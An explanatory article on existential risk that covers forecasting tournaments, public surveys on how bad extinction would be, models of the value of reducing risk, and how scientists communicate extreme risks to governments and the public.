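The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, tried to improve on opinions collected separately by having people debate their forecasts. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were experts, mostly on particular threats, and the rest were superforecasters, people who had already been unusually good at predicting near-term events. Psychologists identify superforecasters by their Brier scores, which are calculated by squaring the difference between forecast and outcome. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not, so a lower average is better. Superforecasters' advantage shrinks when they predict events more than a year away.

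Participants completed four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The institute's full 2023 report gave these medians for the period to 2100.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of people die within five years | 20% | 9% |
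| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 6% | 1% |
| Fewer than 5,000 remain because of AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of about two on catastrophe, six on extinction and eight on extinction caused by artificial intelligence. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *the extinction tournament*, the project's organisers hoped that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would lead to agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite months of discussion and financial rewards for persuasive arguments. Unlike election forecasts, which can be checked within months, forecasts about 2100 could not be checked during the tournament.

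Some of the short-range questions now have answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the 172 questions and found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress in artificial intelligence. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had put the chance of this at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%. Across four such measures, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

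Experts did worse than superforecasters on clean energy. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may simply have expected all kinds of technology to advance faster than superforecasters did, which would explain why they were more accurate about artificial intelligence but less accurate about hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple forecast that nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant relationship between a person's accuracy on these questions and their view of existential risk. The next group of questions has answers due in 2030.

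Asking more people has not narrowed the range of estimates. In a survey of 2,778 artificial intelligence researchers, published in 2024, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or an equally bad outcome from advanced AI, depending on the wording of the question. This difference of 13 percentage points suggests that many respondents had no settled number in mind.

### Speculative research and published numbers

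Every method described here can cover only possibilities that someone has thought of. Kelvin did not know about radioactive heat, the designers of Castle Bravo ignored one kind of lithium, and the physicists in New York overlooked what their own survival implied. Adrian Currie, who co-edited the 2018 special issue of *Futures*, argues that existential risk research therefore needs creativity. Beard and Hobson's summary of his chapter describes this as exploring a wide range of hypotheses instead of working conservatively through fewer, likelier ones. Currie thinks scientists' incentives push them towards conservative work. A researcher who spends years on a strange possibility may find nothing and so have nothing to publish, although ruling it out would make everyone else's estimates more reliable.

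Speculation can also produce alarming numbers with little evidence. Carl Sagan, one of the scientists who modelled nuclear winter, wrote that apocalyptic predictions need better evidence than other claims to be taken seriously. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) takes nearly the opposite position, that a large enough possible harm justifies acting on weaker evidence. It compares artificial intelligence with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large trials from which to calculate exact probabilities, but someone still had to decide whether to launch, and doing nothing was one of the options. The two views can be reconciled, because Sagan was writing about what to believe, and a person can take precautions against something they don't expect to happen.

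Officials want probabilities because they have to make decisions, but that doesn't show that any particular figure is good enough to publish. Beard, Rowe and Fox found that researchers kept repeating poorly made estimates when better ones existed. They attribute some of the false precision to experts protecting their reputations, since admitting uncertainty or explaining their reasoning gives critics something to attack. The experts Manheim interviewed would not let him quote them because they thought even discussing such an extreme outbreak could damage their standing. A probability of extinction also leaves out most of what matters in choosing a policy, including long-run effects that some philosophers think nobody knows how to weigh (a problem they call complex cluelessness).

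A writer who calls a risk "small" without giving a number may mean one in a hundred or one in a million, and readers cannot tell which, though they may misread a percentage too. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses one set of terms for how likely an outcome is and another for how confident its authors are in the finding. Beard, Rowe and Fox recommend the same practice. An estimate of existential risk is worth publishing if its author specifies the event and the period, explains the method and states how far wrong the estimate could be. Without these details, readers cannot tell that "one in six" refers to an eruption like Tambora's in one publication and to the end of humanity's prospects in another.

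## How bad extinction would be, and how much should be given up to prevent it

How much a society should spend on lowering the probability of extinction depends on how bad extinction would be, as well as how likely it is. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Hardly anyone disputes that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit asked which step is worse, from peace to 99% or from 99% to 100%. He expected most people to choose the first step, since it includes nearly all the deaths. He thought the second made a much greater difference, because humanity could recover from the smaller war but would lose its whole future in the larger one.

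### What different moral views count as the loss

The total view, which total utilitarians hold, counts the well-being of people who have not been born as much as that of people alive now. With eight billion people alive, killing the last 1% in Parfit's example would mean 80 million deaths. On Bostrom's low estimate of 10^16 future lives, it would also prevent more than a million times as many lives as there are people today. If those lives would be good on average, then on this view losing them is almost all of what makes extinction bad, so a painless extinction would be nearly as bad as a violent one.

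On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. The philosopher Jan Narveson, for example, favoured making people happy but was neutral about creating more happy people. On these views, people who never exist lose nothing, so Parfit's last step, from 99% of people dying to everyone dying, is terrible only because another 80 million people die, about a hundredth as many as in the step before. If everyone became infertile and lived out a comfortable life, extinction would be bad mainly for the last generation, who would grow old with nobody to look after them.

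A person-affecting view can still justify a lot of spending. If a programme costing $250 billion lowered the chance of everyone's death by 0.1 percentage points, it would save eight million lives in expectation, at about $31,000 each. Governments of rich countries pay far more to prevent a death on the roads. A donor might save more lives per dollar elsewhere, since the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that bed nets could save a life from malaria for about $5,000.

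Policies that change who is born pose a problem for these views. If governments let the climate deteriorate, the people alive in 2200 will be different individuals from those who would have been born under a better policy. None of them will be worse off as a result, because they would not otherwise have existed. On a strict person-affecting view, the policy's effects on those people therefore give no reason to object to it, a conclusion few supporters of the view are happy to accept.

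Other philosophers give priority to preventing suffering. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, compares two reckless drivers. One speeds to get an injured stranger to hospital in time to prevent chronic pain, and the other speeds to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Both put pedestrians at slightly greater risk, but only the first seems justified. Knutsson concludes that exposing people to extreme harm without their consent is especially hard to justify when the benefit does not relieve anything bad.

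Knutsson applies this to plans for a vast future civilisation, which might go well or might contain suffering on a scale never seen on Earth. The victims of the bad version would not be the same individuals as the happy people of the good one, so working for that future risks some people's agony for other people's happiness. To him, the absence of new happy lives is no more a disaster than a lifeless planet staying lifeless. He counts the deaths and pain involved in an extinction like any other deaths and pain. He would generally support measures against extinction only if they do not make large-scale suffering more likely, which would include preventing wars but might exclude settling space.

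One objection to Knutsson's argument is that every parent exposes a child to some risk of terrible suffering without the child's consent. Knutsson partly accepts this, and calls not creating someone an exceptionally effective way to spare them personal disasters. Most people do not think ordinary parenthood needs such a strong justification. His argument is more persuasive when applied to projects that would create enormous numbers of beings in unforeseeable conditions.

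Some philosophers think extinction would be uniquely bad for reasons that have little to do with adding up happiness. Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a species or a language might be. On this view, people have a reason to make sure that humanity continues, but no reason to make it as numerous as possible. Samuel Scheffler asks what you would do if you knew that you would live a normal lifespan but the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after your death. He thinks many activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would come to seem pointless. If he is right, much of what makes life meaningful for people now alive depends on future generations.

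Scheffler's argument applies best to an extinction that people see coming, since a sudden one would leave nobody to feel the loss of purpose. Frick's view covers both cases but gives no clear way to compare the value of humanity's survival with that of curing a disease today. Neither view directly implies the enormous losses that the total view does, because neither makes the loss proportional to the number of people who might have lived.

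Human extinction might also benefit other species. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, many after short lives in cramped sheds, and destroy the habitats of countless others. Anyone who gives animals' suffering significant weight has to set it against the value of human lives. But farmed animals might do better if people survived and changed their habits. Wild animals also suffer from hunger, parasites and disease, and no species except humans could treat them or stop an asteroid. The argument is stronger as a criticism of how people behave now than as a prediction that the world would be better without them for the next billion years.

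### What surveys find

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about public opinion. In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad. Other participants then ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which was greater, the difference between no catastrophe and 80% or the difference between 80% and 100%. Those who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

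In the main study, researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions. In the basic version, a catastrophe killed people. In two others, it killed zebras or made people infertile. A fourth version added a reminder that survivors could go on to a long future. In the fifth, utopian version, humanity would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression if it survived. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans. They used only the basic and utopian versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people, recruited mostly through effective altruist channels, who considered existential risk the most important cause.

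| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.*

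Parfit was right about what most people think. Schubert and colleagues attribute the low figures in the basic version to participants focusing on the immediate victims and so overlooking the long term. The results of the infertility version support this explanation in the British sample, but the effect was not statistically significant in the American one. The zebra result could also be because people are used to thinking of animals as species to conserve and of humans as individuals.

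The reminder told participants nothing they could not have worked out themselves, so its effect suggests that some had not considered the future. The utopian version changed the facts, and a person could consistently give one answer when the future is uncertain and another when it is certain to be wonderful. The 77% therefore does not measure what people would think about the real future after careful reflection. In the preliminary survey, Americans expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

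*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% to 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample called extinction within a century bad. Between 6% and 9% called it good, and the rest said neither. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. Concern about lost progress is closer to Frick's view than to counting the future happiness lost.

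How much priority people gave to preventing extinction depended a great deal on the question. Of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when 251 others ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, and their median threshold for making it the top priority was 30%. Among Chinese respondents, the medians were 15% and 40%.

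Coleman and colleagues also tried to raise the priority people give to extinction. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half were first asked how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be to deserve top priority. This lowered the probability of human extinction they required for top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but when they compared extinction directly with health care and other issues, they gave it no more priority than the other half did. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value did not raise the priority people gave to extinction either, and it lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%. Participants may have fixed views about priorities, or they may care about something the questions did not measure, such as a special duty to people who need help now.

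### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Surveys cannot show whether the public or the specialists are right. Many specialists rely on an argument about the number of future lives at stake. Bostrom multiplied his figure of 10^16 future lives by a reduction in existential risk of one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, and got 10^8. On this reasoning, that reduction is worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. David Thorstad doubts some of Ord's estimates of risk. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts the total view for the sake of argument but disputes the calculation.

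He begins with a simple model that Ord had also used. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity gets through it, and after extinction there is no more value. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is:

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

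If v is 1 and r is 0.2, the future is worth 0.8/0.2, or 4. Humanity could last for a billion years, but with a one in five chance of dying out each century, the expected value of its future is only that of four centuries.

Suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, and later risks stay the same. If humanity survives the century, it has gained one century and still has a future worth four, so survival is worth five centuries. The chance of survival rises from 0.80 to 0.82, so the value of the future rises from 0.80 × 5 = 4.0 centuries to 0.82 × 5 = 4.1, a gain of a tenth of a century.

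Cutting the risk by a given fraction yields the same gain at any level of risk. If people cut the risk r by a fraction f, the chance of survival rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, so the gain is f × v, which doesn't depend on r. At a risk of 2% a century, survival is worth 50 instead of 5, but cutting the risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points, so the gain is again 0.1. Even eliminating this century's risk would add no more than one century's value.

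That is still a great deal, since a century contains billions of lives, but it is far less than Bostrom's result. At that value, a very small reduction in risk could be worth less than lifting a few people out of poverty. If people remove a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction, the gain is smaller when the risk is high. Removing 0.1 percentage points adds 0.005 centuries at a risk of 20% and 0.5 centuries at a risk of 0.2%.

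The model is crude, and Thorstad tries several changes that make it more favourable to prevention. Later centuries might be better or more populous than this one, so value could grow linearly, making the tenth century worth ten times as much as the first, or with the square of time, making it worth a hundred times as much. People might also found institutions that reduce the risk in every future century, not just their own.

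| Assumption | Gain at 20% risk per century | Gain at 0.2% risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value grows linearly | 0.5 | 50 |
| Value grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 49,950 |
| The cut applies in every century | 0.6 | 56 |

*Value of cutting risk by a tenth, in units of the present century's value.*

Except in the simple model, every gain is much larger at the lower risk. People who argue for preventing extinction usually emphasise how dangerous the present is. Thorstad argues that this weakens their case if the danger never ends, because a very dangerous world probably has a short future whatever anyone does this century.

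### Whether the danger will pass

Reducing the risk most clearly regains a large value if the danger is assumed to be temporary. Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has acquired the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. If humanity gets through that period and the risk then falls permanently, surviving this century could lead to a very long future. The table again shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, using the formula from *High risk, low reward*, but for a danger of 20% a century that lasts for a certain time and then drops.

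| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

For great sacrifices to prevent extinction to be worthwhile, the danger has to end soon and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first should do almost anything to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die within the year and might do better to enjoy the time left.

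Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the danger to pass. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but he replies that neither explains how this would lower the risk by the required amount. If nations united, for instance, they would consider harm to everyone, not only to their own citizens. But a country with 5% of the world's people would already count 5% of the harm from extinction, so unity would make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to it.

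The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that people should spend more on safety as they get richer, because they gain less from each additional purchase and have more to lose. In his model, risk first rises with economic growth and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but in the model the danger comes from consumption, while most people who think the risk is high blame new technology. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way. In practice, each country would rather let others pay for safety, and politicians rarely win elections by protecting people who will live a thousand years from now.

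Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with one in six from all causes. A colony on Mars might not escape an engineered disease that travellers carried there, or a hostile artificial intelligence that had already taken over the Earth. Colonies around distant stars would be safer, but people will not reach many of them for thousands of years.

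Thorstad deliberately leaves out an important possibility, that advanced artificial intelligence could end the danger by helping a single authority to manage every other risk. Ord attributes more than half of his total risk to artificial intelligence, and someone who shares his view may think that the technology will either ruin humanity's prospects or secure them within a century or two. That would be the short period of danger followed by safety that the argument needs. But this view is speculative, since powerful systems could create new risks as easily as they remove old ones.

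Even a small chance that humanity is in a time of perils can greatly strengthen the case for prevention. If the danger lasted two centuries and the risk then fell to one in a million per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 16,000 centuries. Someone who gave this scenario only a 1% chance should still value the cut at about 160 centuries, compared with 0.1 in the simple model. A critic therefore has to show that the scenario is extremely improbable, not just unproven.

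The alternative is to reject the way expected value treats small chances. Someone who always maximizes expected value must give up a guaranteed large benefit for any chance, however small, of a sufficiently larger one. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many regard it as a reason to doubt the theory. A 1% chance is not tiny in this sense, since people insure their houses against much less likely events. The objection is more serious when the case for a project depends on a one in a billion chance of making any difference.

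### Population and background risk

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) examines why published estimates are so large. Bostrom's calculation treats existential risk as a one-time danger, but the risk recurs every century. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting the billion years Bostrom imagines, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million every century. That is roughly one hundred-thousandth of Ord's estimate for the next hundred years.

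If the risk instead stays at 20% a century, and one billion people are alive at a time and live for a hundred years each, as Bostrom assumes, then lowering this century's risk by one-millionth of a percentage point would save about 50 lives in expectation, not a hundred million. Bostrom's figure is correct if humanity is almost certain to be safe once it has survived the present danger. His argument therefore also depends on the time of perils, although he does not mention it in the calculation.

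Thorstad's second complaint is that estimates for one hazard often ignore the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%, in a world where ten billion people would otherwise live on for a million years. One of their three models put the cost at $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. If humanity also faces other dangers, so that the total risk is 20% a century, the programme saves far fewer future lives, because something else would probably cause extinction long before the million years were up. The cost then rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 for each year of life saved, and to between $35,000 and $100,000 if the programme lowers the risk only in the present century.

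Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities provide a year of life for about $100. On these numbers, a donor should choose the charities. A government might still choose the programme, since many governments consider treatments worthwhile at tens of thousands of dollars per year of life. At a total risk of 1% a century, the present-century programme costs $1,800 to $5,000 per year of life in the model, which most rich countries would pay.

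He also doubts that the future will contain as many people as longtermists suppose. William MacAskill, another leading longtermist, has drawn humanity's possible future as five million stick figures, each standing for ten billion people. That assumes the population stays near ten billion for 500 million years. But birth rates have fallen below two children per woman in most rich countries. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the world average settled at 1.66, only twenty to thirty billion more people would ever be born, which is two or three of MacAskill's figures.

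That projection is a good reason not to assume that people will fill all the space available, but it is a weak guide to the distant future. At 1.66 children per woman, each generation is about 17% smaller than the last, so ten billion people would shrink to a few thousand in roughly 80 generations, or a little over two thousand years. The projection holds only if parents and governments let the decline continue all that time. Thorstad thinks neither new technology nor groups with many children are likely to reverse the trend soon. He presents the projection as the best available demography rather than a certainty, and says that even a moderate chance of decline should lower the estimates.

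The assumption matters even for people who expect humanity to settle the galaxy. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on global health with spending it on reducing extinction risk, in a model where settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light. Reducing extinction risk was the better choice only if the later risk of extinction was below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad changed only the speed, supposing that each new colony takes a thousand years to fill up before anyone wants to leave. The later risk then had to be below about 0.15% a century.

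### Whether to maximise the chance of an acceptable future

Even if the long-term future deserves priority, preventing existential catastrophe may not be the best way to improve it. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule does not distinguish a barely acceptable future from a nearly perfect one.

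William MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject maxipok in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They imagine that terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the danger but make the future permanently 5% worse, by reducing cultural diversity and locking in more authoritarian control. If a good future is worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the world government (0.99 × 100) and 95 with it. Under maxipok, the world government is still the better choice, because only the 1% chance of extinction counts.

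They divide the effect of any action in the same way. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the value of the future if humanity avoids it. If an action changes these to P′ and K′, the gain in expected value is:

(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K)

The left-hand part is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the right-hand part is the benefit of making a surviving civilisation better. For the world government, the first is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so the net result is a loss of 4.

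The example's conclusion depends on its numbers. If the terrorists had a 10% chance of success, the future without a world government would be worth 90, and the government would be the better choice. Maxipok would still be a good rule if the possible effects on K were always small. Bostrom defended it on roughly these grounds, saying that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad. Any good enough civilisation might also approach the best possible one over time, in which case making a surviving civilisation slightly better in advance would achieve little.

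Researchers at Forethought doubt that futures divide so neatly. A dictator with permanent power could create almost any kind of society and might never want to learn what is morally best. Different groups might also split up outer space, with some using their share well and others badly, which would leave the total value somewhere in the middle.

Another defence of the division is that value has an upper limit, so any pleasant future comes close to the maximum. MacAskill and Assadi think this may be true of good outcomes but not of suffering, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems much worse than a smaller one. They point out that if good outcomes soon reach a limit but bad ones do not, a minute chance of suffering across billions of trillions of star systems would make human survival bad on balance. Defending maxipok this way could therefore lead someone to favour extinction.

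A supporter of maxipok could also reply that most changes do not last, since kingdoms fall and values shift, whereas extinction is permanent. MacAskill and Assadi answer that artificial general intelligence could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because machines can copy themselves exactly and check the copies against the original. They consider such a lock-in at least as likely this century as extinction. They support this with a plausible mechanism but no calculation, and there is reason for caution because many past rulers wrongly expected their institutions to last forever.

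Thorstad's model also limits MacAskill and Assadi's argument. With a constant risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth four centuries, so making all of it 5% better adds only 0.2 centuries. That is twice the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, but neither gain is astronomical, because both depend on how long the future lasts. The strongest reply to MacAskill and Assadi may be the practical one that nearly everyone would recognise a pandemic that killed all humans as a disaster, while people disagree about which values and institutions deserve to last. An attempt to improve a lock-in could easily make it worse, so maxipok might remain the safer rule even if it is sometimes wrong.

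### When prevention may add to the danger

Even measures against a single obvious hazard can backfire. A system that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. The chance of a large natural impact in the next century is about 1 in 120,000. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody would misuse the system to cause one in that time, the system would be twelve times as dangerous as the natural threat. Nobody knows the true chance of misuse, but *High risk, low reward* notes that Ord, who wants more work on existential risk, considers deflection research a bad idea because of this risk.

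John Halstead found a similar problem in his 2018 paper on whether scientists should study cooling the planet with reflective particles. He assumed for the sake of argument that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important. The method might prevent the worst effects of extreme warming, including wars. He thought critics had exaggerated the danger of a cooling programme suddenly stopping, known as termination shock. But countries might fight over who controls the temperature, and a government that expected a technical solution might do less to cut emissions.

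Hilary Greaves calls this kind of situation complex cluelessness. There are specific reasons to think that research on cooling the planet would reduce the overall risk, and specific reasons to think it would increase it. These do not cancel out as the possibilities do in her case of the stranger at the roadside, where helping and walking past are equally likely to lead to a future dictator. Suppose the research would lower the risk of a climate catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and raise the risk of a catastrophic war by somewhere between 0.01 and 1 point. The net effect could then be anything from a 0.09-point decrease in total risk to a 0.9-point increase. Someone could pick a figure in the middle and calculate an expected value, but the result would depend on a choice that the evidence does not support.

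Many longtermists hoped that preventing extinction would avoid the problem, because survival seems a clear enough goal even if nobody can predict what survivors will do. Thorstad is less confident, because researchers had left at least three important factors out of their calculations and there may be others that nobody has noticed. His point applies to his own models too, since an omitted factor could make prevention more or less valuable. Artificial intelligence could do either, depending on whether it ends or prolongs the time of perils.

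Halstead tentatively favoured research, starting with questions of security and governance. Political scientists can study, without building any equipment, how countries might react to a cooling programme, and their findings could help to settle whether the method would make war more or less likely. But even this work could weaken efforts to cut emissions if politicians took it as a sign that an alternative was on its way.

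## How existential risk is communicated to the public and to governments

The way scientists describe research on cooling the planet partly determines how politicians react to it. Different audiences also need different things from scientists. A minister in an emergency needs an answer to a particular question, often within hours. An official who divides a budget between hazards needs a way to compare them. Members of the public can do little to prepare for the end of humanity, but they vote, give money and decide which warnings to believe.

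Some warnings about existential risk have reached very few people. In *Risk communication strategies for the very worst of cases*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes a project from 2017 and 2018 on how to talk about biological disasters that could change the course of civilisation. The Center notes that only a small set of scientists and organisations, mostly in Europe and the United States, were worried about such disasters.

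### Scientific advice during the Fukushima accident

In March 2011 a tsunami about 15 metres high cut the power to the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The Japanese authorities evacuated the surrounding area, and British ministers had to decide whether to evacuate British nationals too.

Britain has a standing system for such questions. According to CSaP, a centre for science and policy at Cambridge, the Government Office for Science runs SAGE, a group of scientific advisers that reports to COBR, the government's emergency committee. During the accident, the advisers modelled where a radioactive plume might travel and prepared a "reasonable worst case". This is the worst outcome that advisers consider plausible enough to plan for, which excludes outcomes that are merely conceivable. It gives ministers a definite scenario to base decisions on while the facts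 are still uncertain.

Claire Craig, who worked on risk in British central government, discussed the accident in a paper for the 2018 special issue of *Futures*. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that she thinks politicians mainly want to avoid failing to act when they should, while scientists may worry more about reporting a finding that is not robust.

These two fears can lead to very different thresholds. Suppose a minister thinks that leaving people in the path of a plume would be 100 times as bad as evacuating them needlessly. If p is the probability that the plume will reach them, evacuation is better when 100 × p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/101, about 1%. A scientist who waits to be 95% sure before warning anyone would stay silent in most cases where the minister would want to act.

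Even if a scientist reports only the probability and leaves the decision to the minister, the wording still matters. "We have no evidence that the plume will reach Tokyo" could mean that the advisers have checked and found nothing, or that they have not checked. Craig considers the choice of language central to explaining any risk, ordinary or extreme.

Truthout's *Risky Advice*, a 2011 commentary, blames technological surprises such as Fukushima on the way people develop and communicate scientific advice. It argues that governments increasingly use science to support what are really policy decisions. For example, whether a 1% risk is acceptable is a policy decision, and an adviser who simply calls an area "safe" makes that decision for the minister.

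The British approach is harder to apply to the most extreme risks. Advisers on Fukushima could use reactor physics and the record of earlier accidents to rule out some outcomes. Nobody has a comparable record for engineered pandemics or advanced artificial intelligence, and some experts would say the reasonable worst case is extinction. Craig suggests using pictures, stories and games when a risk is hard to describe precisely. Shahar Avin, for example, guided the development of an addition to the computer game *Civilization V* in which players deal with artificial intelligence.

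### A colour for each risk

*Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (A. Turchin and Denkenberger, 2017) proposes a colour-coded scale that officials could use to compare hazards. It adapts the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how dangerous an asteroid is. Turchin and Denkenberger think exact probabilities are misleading for most existential risks, because the evidence supports at best a rough order of magnitude. Green, yellow and orange therefore each cover a hundredfold range of probability. The scale matches each colour to one of the six levels of response that Tonn and Stiefel had set out.

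| Colour | Chance of human extinction in the next 100 years | Example | Matching response |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becomes a red giant | Do nothing |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | An asteroid like the one that struck at the end of the Cretaceous | Minor tax incentives and programmes |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | An eruption the size of Toba | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax |
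| Orange | 0.1–10% | Full-scale nuclear war | Projects as large as the Manhattan Project |
| Red | 10–100% | Artificial intelligence that people cannot control | Rationing, population control, strict regulation |
| Purple | Imminent | A crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 | An economy on an extreme war footing |

Asteroids are easy to place on the color scale. Turchin and Denkenberger put the chance of an extinction-causing impact at about one in a million per century (0.0001%), which is green.

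Estimating the existential risk from nuclear war takes another step, because a nuclear war is more likely to destroy civilisation than to kill everyone directly. They put the chance of a nuclear war that destroys civilisation at roughly 10% this century, and assume that one such collapse in ten would become an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives a 1% risk, which is rated orange.

The colour does not show how uncertain that figure is. The figure relies on the fault-tree study by Barrett, Baum and a colleague, which put the chance of an accidental war between the United States and Russia at between 0.02% and 7% a year. If the annual chance stayed the same, the chance of at least one such war in a century would be from 2% to more than 99%. Even if every such war led to collapse, the chance of an existential catastrophe would be between 0.2% and 10%. That whole range is orange,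 so the colour is fairly robust, but an official who saw only "orange" would not learn whether the war itself was unlikely or almost certain.

The colour also combines how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be. In a more detailed table, Turchin and Denkenberger give natural pandemics, engineered diseases and hostile artificial intelligence the same probability, between 1% and 10% this century, but colour them yellow, orange and red respectively. They assume that the pandemic would kill more than a billion people, the engineered disease would kill everyone, and the artificial intelligence could destroy all life on Earth. A reader who disagreed with the assumption about artificial intelligence would need to know that the red depended on it.

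Some colours depend on judgements that are not in the table. The published estimate of the danger that a particle collider will create strangelets would place it in white, but Turchin and Denkenberger colour collider experiments green because of unknowns and because an accident might also destroy other civilisations. The responses matched to the colours are also a problem, since population control would do nothing to make artificial intelligence safer.

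A short explanation beside each colour would remove much of the difficulty. In *Strategic analysis of environmental policy risks*, Prpich, Dagonneau and colleagues took this approach with British policy teams, adding written accounts of the risks to their coloured charts.

### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock reduces all the dangers to one number. The Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets it every year. The board's members specialise in nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies, and they consult a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), published on 27 January, the board moved the Clock closer to midnight than ever before. The Clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight at the end of the Cold War, and the *Bulletin* has since switched from counting minutes to counting seconds, according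 to the Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026).

The board bases the setting on its interpretation of the year's events. In 2026 it cited fighting between India and Pakistan, American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, and the approaching end of the last major treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. It also cited record levels of carbon dioxide, the military use of artificial intelligence, and the possible creation of "mirror life", bacteria built from mirror images of natural molecules. Such bacteria might escape normal controls on growth. The board thought the rise of autocracy made all these threats harder to reverse.

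The Doomsday Clock statement contains no formula for converting these events into seconds, so a reader who thinks the board is too pessimistic about Iran cannot work out how far the Clock should move back. The danger is not necessarily twelve times as great now, at 85 seconds to midnight, as it was at seventeen minutes. The board sets the Clock once a year, so a crisis as short as the Cuban missile crisis could begin and end without affecting it.

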